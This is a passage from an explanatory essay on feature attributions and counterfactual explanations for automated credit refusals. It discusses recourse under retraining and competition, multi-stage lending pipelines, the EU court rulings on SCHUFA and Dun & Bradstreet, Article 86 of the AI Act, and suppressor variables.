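Now suppose the lender has no fixed threshold and funds the 100 applicants with the lowest scores each day. On Monday 100 other people apply, and the highest score among them is 5. Our applicant scores 6, so she ranks 101st and the lender refuses her. If she had applied on Tuesday, when only 99 others applied, the lender would have funded her. Her record is identical on both days, so none of her features accounts for the difference.

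An analyst can still calculate Shapley values for Monday's refusal, counting the number of applicants as a player alongside her three marks. If ties go to whoever applied first, and she did, then she would have got the loan with any one mark cleared or with one fewer rival.

| Compared with | Utilisation | History | Inquiries | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant without marks, on Monday | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | not a player |
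| An applicant without marks, on Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| The applicant who came 100th on Monday | 0 | 0 | 1 | not a player |
| Herself on Tuesday | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An attribution to her own features is arguably still meaningful, even though the same features would have earned her an approval a day later. On Monday there were 101 applicants for 100 places, so the quota meant the lender had to refuse one person, and the features determined which one. The attribution explains why the lender refused her and not the applicant who came 100th, and anyone who can run the model on both records can check it.

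That reply defends a narrower claim than a reader of the letter might assume. The attribution holds only for Monday's applicants, and it doesn't show that she fell short of any standard, because the lender had none. She also can't learn from it what score she will need next time. A US letter would probably still list only her features, because the official commentary limits a lender with a scoring system to factors that the system scored, and the number of rival applicants isn't one of them.

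### Recommended changes after retraining

Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, measured how often recommended changes still work under a new model. They trained a model on one data set and generated, for each person it rejected, a change that would reverse the rejection. They then trained a second model with the same settings on data that was more recent, corrected or from another country, and checked whether it accepted the changed records. The data covered US bail decisions from 1978 and 1980, pupils in Jordan and Kuwait, and the original and corrected versions of a German credit file.

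The failure rate ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. On the bail data, 97 to 98 per cent of the recommended changes failed when the model was a logistic regression, although both versions were about 95 per cent accurate. When the model was a large set of decision trees, fewer than 1 per cent failed. On the German data, with one type of linear classifier, every change from one method failed and none from another did. The pupil data sets have only 129 and 122 records, so their rates mean little. The wide spread on the other data sets still shows that a lender can't tell from a model's accuracy whether its old advice will hold.

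Rawal and colleagues also argue that cheap changes fail more often than expensive ones. A method that looks for the smallest sufficient change stops just past the threshold, where a slight shift is enough to undo it. In their simplest case, both models are linear, the distance by which recommended records clear the old threshold follows an exponential distribution with mean $1/\rho$, and the threshold tightens by $\delta$. The share of recommendations that fail is then

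$$1 - e^{-\rho\delta}$$

Suppose the margins by which recommended records clear a threshold are exponentially distributed. If the average margin is 2 points and the threshold tightens by 1 point, 39 per cent of the records fail. If the average margin is only 1 point, 63 per cent fail. The exponential distribution is assumed for convenience, but the finding that smaller margins lead to more failures doesn't depend on it. A good counterfactual explanation is therefore fragile, because it recommends no more change than is needed to clear the current threshold.

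Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, responded by building a safety margin into the recommendation. Their method looks for the record that does best under the worst model shift from an allowed set $\Delta$:

$$x'' = \arg\min_{x'}\ \max_{\delta \in \Delta}\ \ell\left(f_{w+\delta}(x'), 1\right) + \lambda\, c(x, x')$$

Here $w$ stands for the model's weights, $\delta$ for a shift in them, $\ell$ for a penalty when the shifted model doesn't accept the record, $c$ for the cost of the change and $\lambda$ for the importance of cost. One test used 2,102 small-business loans from California between 1989 and 2012, with a logistic regression retrained on shifted data. The table gives the cost as the total size of the changes.

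| Method | Average cost | Accepted by the original model | Accepted by the retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest record that reverses the refusal | 3.57 | 100% | 31% |
| Smallest change among realistic values | 1.50 | 100% | 16% |
| Robust recommendation | 3.14 | 99% | 98% |

When effort was measured by simulated judgements of which features are harder to change, the ordinary recommendations remained valid in 26 and 9 per cent of cases, and the robust ones again in 98 per cent. The robust recommendations required about twice as much effort from the borrower as the least demanding method on the first measure, and about four times as much on the second.

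The margin protects only against shifts up to the size the analyst allowed for. The method also replaces a neural network with a local linear approximation from LIME. Even on the original network, only 78 to 85 per cent of the robust recommendations for the German credit data worked.

### When many people follow the same advice

Advice can also fail because it succeeds in changing people's behaviour. Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Right Expectations*, simulated 100 applicants competing for ten places in each of 50 rounds. The ten with the highest scores got a place and left, between eight and twelve newcomers arrived, and everyone else received advice on how to reach the latest threshold. The researchers repeated each setting 20 times. They measured *recourse reliability*:

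$$RR_t = \frac{|C_t \cap P_t|}{|C_t|}$$

where $C_t$ contains the people who acted and reached the previous round's threshold, and $P_t$ those who got a place in round $t$.

In one version, people either followed the advice exactly or did nothing. When roughly half or more of them acted and at least nine newcomers arrived each round, reliability fell close to zero, even though the threshold hardly moved. If half of the 90 people rejected in the first round raise their scores to the threshold, 45 people have the same score, and at most ten of them can get a place. So a lender could announce a threshold, keep it unchanged and still turn away most of the people who reached it.

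In other versions, people improved by varying amounts, and the threshold drifted up or down. People who had followed the advice still missed out when the threshold rose, and when it fell they got their places but had done more than they needed to. Fonseca and colleagues found few settings in which the threshold stayed steady. Their applicants had only two features, both randomly generated, so the simulation shows how advice can fail but can't estimate how often it fails at a bank.

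Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, studied the same problem with a fixed scoring model and real data on income and credit. If a lender accepts a share $\alpha$ of applicants, at most $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ of the people it first rejected can later get in, even if they take every place. For a lender that accepts one in five, that limit is a quarter. Each person who gets in this way displaces someone who would otherwise have been accepted.

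Advising every rejected applicant who could reach the old threshold within their effort limit to aim for it took effort on their part but barely raised their acceptance rate. Higher targets worked better. On census income data from California, raising each person's effort limit from 0.25 to 1.5 increased the acceptance rate among rejected people from 9.6 to 51.4 per cent and their average effort from 0.05 to 1.11. A single target for everyone did about as well with an average effort of 0.61, so tailoring targets to individuals wasted effort in that test.

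Jabbari's method also selects whom to advise, which spares some people useless effort. On another set of income data, it advised 84 per cent of the rejected men who could have reached the old threshold but only 67 per cent of the rejected women who could have done so. Jabbari notes that the method is not designed to produce equal outcomes. A lender that used it would have to justify giving some refused applicants no advice.

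Two papers address how to make advice last. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) considers retraining on data that include people who followed the advice. It requires the retrained model to accept everyone whose changes would have satisfied the original model, however much of the new data the lender uses. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) trains a system to recommend changes that stay valid for a chosen period while applicants compete for limited places. It reports a trade-off between how feasible the changes are and how long they stay valid.

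### Promises, safety margins and disclosure

Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue the law should treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise. An applicant who made the recommended changes would get the loan even if the model had changed in the meantime. This protects her effort by moving the risk to the lender, who might have to lend in a recession on terms set in a boom, even if the changes had not made her more likely to repay. Having the promise expire after, say, a year would limit that risk.

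But under a quota, other applicants would bear part of it. If 30 people arrive with promises on a day with 100 places, everyone else competes for 70. A lender that had to keep its promises would also have reason to make fewer of them or demand larger changes.

Fonseca and colleagues suggest the weaker step of telling people that if they make certain changes by a certain date, they have a stated percentage chance of success. This costs the lender little and is more honest than an unqualified recommendation. But to calculate that chance, the lender needs to know how many refused applicants will reapply and how much they will improve, and telling applicants the percentage may affect how many try.

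Robust recommendations require extra effort from applicants, and Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) argue in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* that this burden falls unevenly. Advice is more likely to stay valid under a new model when it directs people towards records that closely resemble those of many past successes, and those records mostly belong to the majority group. In experiments on 36 data sets from fairness research, recommendations that stayed valid more often generally went with larger gaps between groups in the effort needed to follow them. A safety margin also makes the advice less accurate as an explanation. If the lender tells our applicant to improve both her utilisation and her history, when improving utilisation alone would have been enough in March, the plan is safer but misleads her about what she needed to change to get the loan.

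Ganesh and colleagues would share the burden by having the lender train several equally accurate models at each update and deploy the one that honours the most past recommendations. If a random one of these models would accept a person with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independently drawn models accepts her is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

For $p = 0.3$ and five models, that is 83 per cent. But the formula applies to one person at a time, and the lender can deploy only one model for everybody. In the experiments, picking the best of ten or a hundred models helped most where about half of the recommendations would have stayed valid anyway, and did little where almost none would. The old and new data in each experiment also came from the same population. After a recession, every accurate model might refuse the people the lender had advised.

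The lender could also disclose the threshold and how far the applicant's score was from it. If the score is a plain sum, she can then use her list of points to work out how far above or below the threshold each change would have put her. Barocas and colleagues warn that generous disclosure, such as a tool for testing any change, could let outsiders reconstruct the model, and that firms worried about trade secrets and gaming will resist it. Disclosing one applicant's distance from the threshold reveals much less. That distance is measured from a past threshold, so a lender whose threshold moves would also need to publish its range over the past year or so. With a daily quota, the lender could tell the applicant that there were 100 places and she came 101st, which reveals nothing about the model.

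## The decision process around the model

Telling an applicant how far she was from the threshold doesn't help if the lender refused her for another reason. Suppose a new applicant has high card utilisation but nothing else that raises her score. She scores 3, and the lender's threshold for refusal is 4. The lender refuses her anyway because she changed her surname when she married, and the name on her passport no longer matches the name on her credit file.

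If the lender runs SHAP on her application, the software still returns a ranked list. With all applicants as the baseline, as in the earlier examples, her attributions are 1.8 for utilisation, −0.2 for having no recent inquiries and −0.6 for not having a short history. These add up to 1, the gap between her score and the group's average of 2, so the attribution is correct. But none of the three features is the reason for the refusal, because the lender would also have refused someone with the same documents and a score of 0. If the lender takes its reasons from the top of the list, it will cite her card use in the letter. She might then spend months paying down her cards and be refused again under the same identity rule.

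### One application from form to letter

Lenders organise the process in different ways. The table shows one plausible sequence of stages for an application, with an example of what could go wrong at each.

| Stage | What could lead to a refusal | What an attribution of the risk score would show |
|---|---|---|
| Application form | She enters her monthly income in the box for annual income | A contribution from low income, if the model reads income |
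| Credit agency's data | The agency has merged her file with a namesake's | A contribution from high utilisation, although the debt isn't hers |
| Matching and cleaning | The lender's software finds no file under her new surname and treats her as a first-time borrower | A contribution from short history |
| Knock-out rules | The lender refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy | Nothing about the rule |
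| Identity and fraud checks | Her documents don't match, or a separate model flags her as a fraud risk | Nothing about the check |
| Affordability check | The instalment is more than she has left each month | Nothing about the check |
| Risk score | The marks against her add up | Each mark's contribution |
| Threshold | The lender has recently lowered it | Nothing, because the list is the same at every threshold |
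| Human review | An employee distrusts her account of a gap in her employment | Nothing about the employee's judgement |

An error in any of the first three stages reaches the model as an ordinary value. The attribution then points to the right column, but the applicant can't guess that the value in it is wrong. She can catch the mistake if the letter gives the value the model used, because "annual income: 2,500" is obviously wrong to someone who earns 30,000. A letter that gives only "insufficient income" would not alert her.

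The later stages can refuse an application for reasons that the attribution doesn't show. Suppose an applicant with a clean credit record earns 2,400 a month, pays 900 in rent and 500 on other debts, and the lender allows 600 for living costs. That leaves him 400, but the loan he wants has a monthly instalment of 600. The affordability check refuses him, though he would pass if he asked for two thirds of the amount at the same rate and over the same period. The lender's risk model doesn't use income, rent or loan size, so the change that would get him a loan doesn't appear in the attribution.

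Human reviewers can also make decisions that don't follow the model's score. Fernández-Loría and colleagues cite a 2019 field study of a radiology department where AI systems' recommendations often conflicted with the doctors' judgement. The doctors couldn't see how the systems had reached their conclusions and often relied on their own diagnoses. Feature attributions for the systems' outputs would not explain those diagnoses.

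The same questions arise if a lender uses a language model. If the language model reads an applicant's payslips and fills in the income column, a misreading affects the score just as a typing error would. If it drafts the refusal letter from the list of attributions, the letter could read well and still repeat a wrong reason. If it reads the whole file and recommends a decision, there may be no fixed set of columns to attribute the decision to.

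In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee tested how visible a data error is in feature attributions. They trained a model to predict who would die, using US health survey data from 1999 to 2008, and tested it on data from 2009 to 2014. They changed the weight column from kilograms to pounds in the data for 2011 to 2014. The attributions for those years were skewed but had the same general shape as in the training data, and the authors say the error might have been hard to spot without colouring the results by year.

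Attributing the model's *loss*, a measure of how wrong each prediction was, made the error easier to see than attributing the prediction itself. Among people who died, the false weights made many predictions much worse, and the loss attributions showed this clearly. Among survivors, the false weights made the model more confident in predictions that were already correct, because it treated higher weight as protective.

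A lender could use this method to look for faulty data about its borrowers. It would work less well for refused applicants, because calculating the loss requires knowing whether they would have repaid.

### Attributing the refusal to the whole process

The identity example has a technical solution, which is to explain the process instead of the model. Let $r(x)$ equal 1 if the identity rule refuses the applicant and 0 if it doesn't. The outcome of the two stages together is

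$$P(x) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } r(x) = 1 \text{ or } f(x) \ge t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With the identity mismatch as a fourth feature and an applicant with no problems as the reference, the mismatch has a Shapley value of 1 and the other three features get 0. This is because adding the mismatch always turns an acceptance into a refusal, while utilisation alone never does. SHAP can therefore give the right answer here when applied to the right output.

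The answer is less clear when an applicant fails two stages, for example by having all three marks, which give a score of 6, and documents that don't match.

| | Mismatch | Utilisation | History | Inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution of the score | not a feature | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Attribution of the whole process | 7/12 | 3/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

The mismatch gets more than half of the total, but correcting it would not get her the loan. She would also have to clear either her utilisation or both of the other marks, and she can't tell this from the shares.

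It is also debatable whether utilisation contributed to the refusal. If the lender checks identity first and stops at a mismatch, it never calculated her score, so 3/12 describes what would have happened at a stage her application didn't reach. The US requirement to state the factors "actually considered or scored" would favour giving the identity check as the only reason. That would be accurate, but she might then replace her documents, apply again and be refused for reasons the lender could have given her the first time. A more helpful letter would say that the mismatch caused the refusal and that, on her current record, she would probably have failed the later checks.

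Feature attribution can cover the whole process only if somebody can write every stage as a function and run it on altered records, which isn't possible when an employee reviews the file. A simpler solution is for the lender to record which stage ended each application and what data that stage used. If a rule refused the applicant, this record explains the refusal, and Shapley values cannot improve on it.

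### Passing attributions from one model to another

Some stages of the decision process are themselves models, and their outputs become features of the next model. The usual example is a bank that buys a credit score from an agency. An ordinary Shapley calculation requires running the whole chain on altered records, which nobody can do when every firm keeps its model secret. Chen, Lundberg and Lee propose a method in which each firm runs only its own model and the bank sends part of its attribution back to the agency.

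Suppose that a credit agency rates risk from 0 to 100. It gives the applicant 80 and the reference person 30, and attributes 30 of the 50-point gap to her card balance and 20 to her late payments. The bank's model reads the agency's rating and the time she has spent in her job. It scores her 3 points above the reference, and the bank attributes 2 of these points to the rating and 1 to her short time in the job. The bank now sends the 2 to the agency, which scales its own attributions to match:

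$$\psi_i = \phi_i \cdot \frac{\Phi}{s(x) - s(x')}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the agency's attribution for its feature $i$, $\Phi$ is the amount the bank attributed to the rating, and $s(x) - s(x')$ is the gap between the two ratings. Each rating point equals 2/50 = 0.04 bank points, so the agency sends back 1.2 for the card balance and 0.8 for the late payments. With the 1 point for the job, the total is 3.

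The agency's attributions add up to the gap in ratings, and scaling them makes them add up to $\Phi$, so the total always matches. The same is true at every further link, so the chain can have any number of models. When the reference is a group, the firms repeat the calculation for each record in the group and average the results.

The firms have to compare the applicant with the same people. If the agency instead used a reference person with a rating of 60 who differed from her only in having no late payments, it would assign the full 2 points to late payments and none to the card balance. The total would still be 3, so checking the sum would not reveal the mistake.

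Scaling can also hide features that cancel out. Suppose the applicant and the reference both have a rating of 50, because her late payments add 20 and her long history subtracts 20. The bank assigns 0 to the rating, so the agency has nothing to divide and returns 0 for both features. If the bank adds 0.04 points for each rating point, someone with access to both models would give late payments 0.8 and history −0.8. Using many reference records makes this less serious, since few will have exactly her rating, but ties will be common if the agency sells letter grades from A to E.

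Chen, Lundberg and Lee acknowledge that the method doesn't guarantee *implementation invariance*, the requirement that models with identical outputs get identical attributions. In the earlier example, which multiplies two card features and a missed payment, the card features' shares depend on whether the agency or the bank does the multiplying.

A lender also cannot just add the threshold as a last link in the chain. The refusal depends only on the score, so scaling would divide the blame in proportion to the points. The earlier comparison of thresholds showed that this division is wrong at every threshold for the applicant with 6 points.

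To test the method, the researchers divided 22 features from real home equity credit lines among a simulated bank and the two firms that sell it fraud and credit scores. They removed a bought-in risk estimate from the original data for clarity. The attributions the firms passed back showed that the fraud score relied heavily on the age of the person's oldest account, and the credit score on how recently the person had missed payments.

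They then checked the rankings by masking each person's five most important features and measuring how far the bank's prediction moved. The chain method did about as well as the best methods with access to all three models, and was several orders of magnitude faster. This is good evidence about the bank's score, but the test did not include a threshold, rules or a human reviewer. The whole system predicted only moderately well. Given one borrower who repaid reliably and one who did not, it ranked them correctly about 68 per cent of the time.

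Chen, Lundberg and Lee recommend the method mainly for finding faults in models and suggesting scientific leads. For high-stakes decisions, they say it may be better to calculate exact attributions or use a model that people can interpret directly. They add that neither is feasible when separate firms own the models, as with credit scores. The method can still be used in those cases, but they are the kind of decision for which the paper advises more caution, and an applicant should treat the numbers as estimates.

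### A mailing decided by two models

A chain can also branch, with two models feeding one decision, as in the third case study by Fernández-Loría and colleagues, the charity mailing mentioned earlier in the discussion of thresholds. The data come from a 1998 competition to help a US veterans' organisation decide which households to ask for donations. One model predicts the probability of a donation and the other its size, and both use the same 26 features.

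For one selected household, the researchers listed each model's five most important features. Only one, the percentage of Second World War veterans, was on both lists. Neither list shows why the household got a letter, since the organisation ranked households by the product of the two models' estimates. All six counterfactual explanations for the decision contained the household's average past gift and its latest gift, and five also contained the number of recent mailings it had received. None contained whether the household had a male veteran, although that was among the most important features for the models.

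In the model of donation size, the average past gift has a negative SHAP value. Fernández-Loría and colleagues attribute this to the averaging in the Shapley value, where one large negative step can outweigh several small positive ones. Another possible explanation is that the average past gift is also an input to the model of the probability of giving. Suppose a household has a probability of giving of 0.2 and an estimated gift of 30, while the reference has 0.1 and 20. Their expected donations are 6 and 2. The probability accounts for 2.5 of the difference of 4, and the gift size accounts for 1.5.

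Now suppose the average past gift raises the probability by 0.04 and lowers the estimated gift by 2. Scaling these as in the credit example gives

$$\frac{0.04}{0.1}\times 2.5 - \frac{2}{10}\times 1.5 = 1.0 - 0.3 = 0.7$$

A feature that counts against the household in one model can therefore count in its favour overall. Passing the attributions back through both models would show this, but two separate lists of attributions cannot. It would still not show what would have kept the household off the mailing list, which also depends on the other households because the organisation wrote only to the top 5 per cent.

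### Choices made before anyone applies

Some causes of a refusal are choices made before the person applied. Fernández-Loría and colleagues point out that deciding not to lend to someone is different from predicting that they will default, and that a system's decision often doesn't correspond to anything in its training data. Somebody has to choose what the model predicts and how the lender uses the prediction. The charity, for example, could have predicted only the size of the gift, or whether the gift would exceed the cost of asking. Each choice would give a different mailing list and different attributions for the same household.

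A lender must similarly choose what its model predicts. Suppose a seasonal worker falls a month behind on his payments every winter and catches up every spring, with interest. A model trained to predict late payment might add 3 points to his risk score for seasonal work, while one trained to predict whether the lender loses money might add none. If the lender uses the first model and refuses him, an attribution of 3 to seasonal work is correct, but the refusal is due just as much to the decision to predict lateness instead of losses.

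Attributions can't reveal that choice because it isn't a feature. It is the same for every applicant, so it never accounts for a difference between them. For the same reason, attributions can't reveal the choice of columns or the date range of the training data. The choice of whose records to use also matters. Fernández-Loría and colleagues warn against training a model on records of whom a firm selected in the past. A lender that did this would get a model of its former employees' decisions, and the attributions would accurately describe how to imitate those decisions.

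An auditor can find choices such as the model's target only by comparing models or asking people. She could train a second model on a different target and count the applicants whose decisions change, which would show how much the choice matters. That count would describe the lender's policy, and each applicant could then learn whether the choice changed her own decision.

### The SCHUFA ruling

Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) concern a decision process divided between firms. Both interpret the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 prohibits, with some exceptions, decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 15(1)(h) entitles a person subject to such a decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

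In the CJEU's *Case C‑634/21* (2023), a bank had refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information, and that its customers made the decisions.

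The CJEU rejected that division of labour. According to the German court that referred the case, an insufficient score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The CJEU held that when a score plays such a "determining role", producing it is already a decision under Article 22. Otherwise, SCHUFA could decline to explain the score by saying it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain it because it generally doesn't have the information.

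Such scoring is therefore lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The person must also be able to contest the result and get a human to intervene. According to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision-making under the GDPR*, the German court still had to decide whether Germany's law on scoring is a valid legal basis.

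The test in this ruling is about how banks behave, so no attribution can show whether it is met. A score might make the largest contribution in a bank's model for every applicant and still seldom decide the outcome, because an affordability rule refuses most people with low scores anyway. Finding out whether a score plays a determining role requires looking at what happened to the applications with low scores. The court also didn't rule that a score is always a decision, so an agency whose customers often lend to people with low scores could argue that its case is different.

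Under the German law at issue, whether a lender may use a score can also depend on the legal status of the data behind it. A lender may use an agency's score that takes unpaid claims into account only if the claims meet certain conditions, such as that a court has confirmed the claim, that the debtor has acknowledged it, or that the debtor has had at least two written reminders and has not contested it. An attribution of 3 points to an unpaid claim would be the same whether or not the debtor had contested it, although the debtor's objection could determine whether the lender was allowed to use the score.

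### A good score and a refusal

In the second judgment, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the disclosed score could not explain the refusal. A mobile phone company refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked for an explanation, the agency gave her a score and said it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data about her. According to this information, her credit standing was very good.

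The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information was wrong, because the assessment sent to the phone company had led it to treat CK as unable to pay €10 a month. The judgment doesn't establish why the two results differed. The agency may have used other data, another model or an additional rule. Whatever the cause, it lay outside the score the agency had disclosed. A SHAP analysis of that score would have given reasons for approving her.

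"Equal weighting" would not have explained even the disclosed score, because each feature's contribution also depends on how far the person's value is from the reference. If three features each have a weight of 1 and CK's values are 0, 1 and 4 units from the reference, the features contribute 0, 1 and 4. She would need to know her own values and the reference to learn which features mattered.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted much more, including the data used for each factor, the formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let CK check the answers, the expert also proposed that the agency disclose a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

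The CJEU didn't adopt this list as a general standard. It held that people have a right to a concise, understandable explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that requirement. The explanation must let the person understand which of her data the agency used. The CJEU added that, for profiling like CK's, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

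The judgment doesn't mention feature attributions, but its reasoning can be applied to them. A conditional attribution can give a share to data that the model never reads, so it is a poor guide to which data an agency used. An interventional attribution avoids this problem but covers only the model it explains. The court's suggestion about different results is closest to a counterfactual explanation, which is correct only if it accounts for every automated rule that could have refused the person. The court also required the agency to explain how it reached the actual result, and the words "actually applied" are an obstacle to any explanation of a score that didn't determine that result.

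Under the ruling, a firm that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case. A national law can't exclude access as a rule, as Austria's did. This disclosure partly solves the verification problem, because an authority could run the model and compare the results with the explanation, even if the applicant never sees the formula.

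### Article 86 of the AI Act

Under the SCHUFA ruling, a bank's own decision can fall outside Article 22 if an employee makes a real choice. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of those cases. It gives the person affected a right to ask the firm for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the decision procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for firms that use AI, explains that this right applies to decisions based on an AI system's output even when a human takes part.

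A list of attributions can't meet both parts of this duty. It describes how features affected the output, but the firm has to explain what it did with the output. For the applicant with 6 points, a proper answer would be that the model gave a score of 6, the lender refuses scores of 4 or more, and an employee reviewed the file and found no reason for an exception. The 3, 2 and 1 would help explain the score.

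The start date of Article 86 is harder to establish. The AI Omnibus, a law that amends the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the Act became generally applicable on 2 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains that the Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. These include assessing people's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes. Provisions that the Omnibus didn't postpone kept their original dates. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026.

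Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among the postponed sections. A lender could therefore argue that no credit model counts as high-risk until December 2027, so the right doesn't apply yet. An applicant could reply that Annex III names credit assessment, and that lawmakers could have included Article 86 in the list of postponed provisions if they had wanted to delay it. The applicant's reading seems more natural, but the wording doesn't rule out the lender's.

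Even without that doubt, Article 86 would not help everyone in the table of stages. Annex III's entry on credit excludes AI systems that detect financial fraud, so it would not cover a refusal by a fraud model. The applicant who changed her surname would also have no claim if the lender refused her at the passport check, because that decision didn't rest on the score. She has a better argument under the GDPR. If software refused her without any human involvement, the "procedure and principles actually applied" were a comparison of two surnames, which the lender could explain in one sentence.

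## Reading attributions as facts about the world

The debt adviser wants to know what makes people default. Suppose she gets a lender's attributions and concludes that card utilisation drives default, because the model predicts default well, the attributions describe the model correctly, and card utilisation has the largest attribution.

The first two statements can be true while the conclusion is false, because the conclusion also assumes that utilisation is correlated with default among borrowers and that lowering utilisation would lower their risk. The adviser has checked neither assumption. People who distrust attributions usually attack the second, arguing that correlation isn't causation. But the first can also be false, because an accurate model may rely on a feature that has no correlation with the outcome.

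### A useful feature with no link to the outcome

*Suppressors* are features that improve a prediction without being predictive on their own. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. The prevalence of a disease might depend on blood pressure but not on age. But blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model uses age to work out whether a patient's reading is high for their age.

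The same can happen with income. Suppose that whether people repay depends only on their capacity, meaning their pay adjusted for local prices. Employers in expensive towns pay more, so reported income equals capacity plus the local price level. The lender has columns for reported income and the price level, and its model subtracts the second from the first. This recovers capacity exactly, so no model could do better. A high output here indicates a better prospect of repayment, unlike in the earlier risk scores.

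Each quantity is a difference from the national average, and capacity and price level are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. An applicant with average capacity (0) lives in a town with a price level of 2, so she reports an income of 2. The model's output is 0.

| Features known | Interventional value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Reported income only | 2 | 1 |
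| Price level only | −2 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Interventional attribution gives her reported income +2 and the price level −2. Conditional attribution gives them +0.5 and −0.5. Both methods give the price level a negative attribution, although people in expensive towns have the same capacity, on average, as everyone else.

The conditional numbers are more surprising, because that method is supposed to be true to the data. When the price level enters first, the method finds it uninformative, as the 0 in the third row shows. When it enters second, the analyst already knows that the income is 2 and has attributed half of it to capacity. Learning that the town is expensive removes that half, so the price level gets −0.5 when averaged over the two orders. This correctly describes what the price level adds to the prediction, but it doesn't mean that people in expensive towns are worse at repaying.

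The suppressor can also have the largest attribution in magnitude. Take a second applicant in the same town, with a capacity of −1 and therefore a reported income of 1. Her interventional attributions are +1 for income and −2 for the price level. If she moved to a town with average prices, the output would stay at −1 because her income would fall by 2 along with the price level, even though the attributions seem to show that living in her current town puts her at a disadvantage.

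Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked through a more general version, in which the informative feature contains noise that is only partly correlated with the suppressor. If the correlation is $c$ and the noise in the two features has spreads $s_1$ and $s_2$, the best linear model gives them weights in the ratio

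$$1 : -\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}$$

The model uses the second weight to subtract the noise that the suppressor predicts in the informative feature. Wilming and colleagues derived the attributions that about a dozen methods give for this model. Gradients, LIME, integrated gradients and both kinds of SHAP value all give the suppressor a non-zero attribution whenever $c$ is not zero. Keeping only the top-ranked features doesn't reliably remove the suppressor, because its weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature.

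Counterfactual explanations have the same flaw. The smallest change that would raise the second applicant's output from −1 to 0 is half a unit more income together with a price level half a unit lower. If she followed this advice by moving to a slightly cheaper town, her pay would drop by half a unit, the raise would only offset that drop, and her output would rise only to −0.5.

### Should an unassociated feature get zero?

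Haufe and colleagues propose that a method should give a feature non-zero importance only if the feature is statistically associated with the outcome, a requirement they call the *statistical association property*. They argue that a method without this property can't reliably serve most of the purposes people have for attributions, such as checking a model against expert knowledge or making scientific discoveries.

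They also apply the point to audits. Suppose the length of a credit history depends on how carefully someone manages money and on age, because older people have had more time to build one. A model might read age only to remove this advantage. An auditor would then see a sizeable attribution for age and could wrongly conclude that the model treats age as a sign of risk. (Whether the lender may use the column at all is a separate question.)

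The requirement fits the adviser's reading, but it is too strict as a general test. Suppose borrowers earn and borrow in either euros or francs, with all four combinations equally common, and default exactly when the two currencies differ. Neither column is associated with default by itself, since half the borrowers who earn in each currency default, as do half of those who borrow in each. Yet a borrower could avoid default by changing either currency, so a method that had to give both columns zero would miss the only causes of default. Haufe and colleagues mention that scientists hope to use attributions to discover complex interactions between genes, but an interaction of this kind would fail their test.

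Some methods do give suppressors an attribution of zero in the simple examples. The *Pattern* approach, which Haufe developed for linear models, replaces each feature's weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the income example, the output, capacity, is unrelated to the price level, so the price level gets zero and reported income gets a positive value. Later versions extend the idea to nonlinear models.

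Pattern's drawbacks depend on who is using it. The lender's model doubles utilisation and does not use missed payments, but the two features have a correlation of 0.8. The covariance between missed payments and the output is therefore 1.6, so Pattern still gives missed payments a nonzero attribution. In the income example, it gives zero to a feature that the model does use. Both results would mislead the engineer. Pattern suits the adviser better, although it shows her only which features vary with the model's output.

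### Proxies and hidden common causes

Most features in a credit model probably do go along with default, so the adviser's larger problem is the step from association to cause. A *confounder* is a common cause of a feature and the outcome. The feature then works as a *proxy*, a stand-in for something that the model can't see. Job loss could play this role for card utilisation. Suppose 1,000 borrowers fall into four groups:

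| | Borrowers | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost job, high utilisation | 160 | 64 | 40% |
| Lost job, low utilisation | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| Kept job, high utilisation | 160 | 8 | 5% |
| Kept job, low utilisation | 640 | 32 | 5% |

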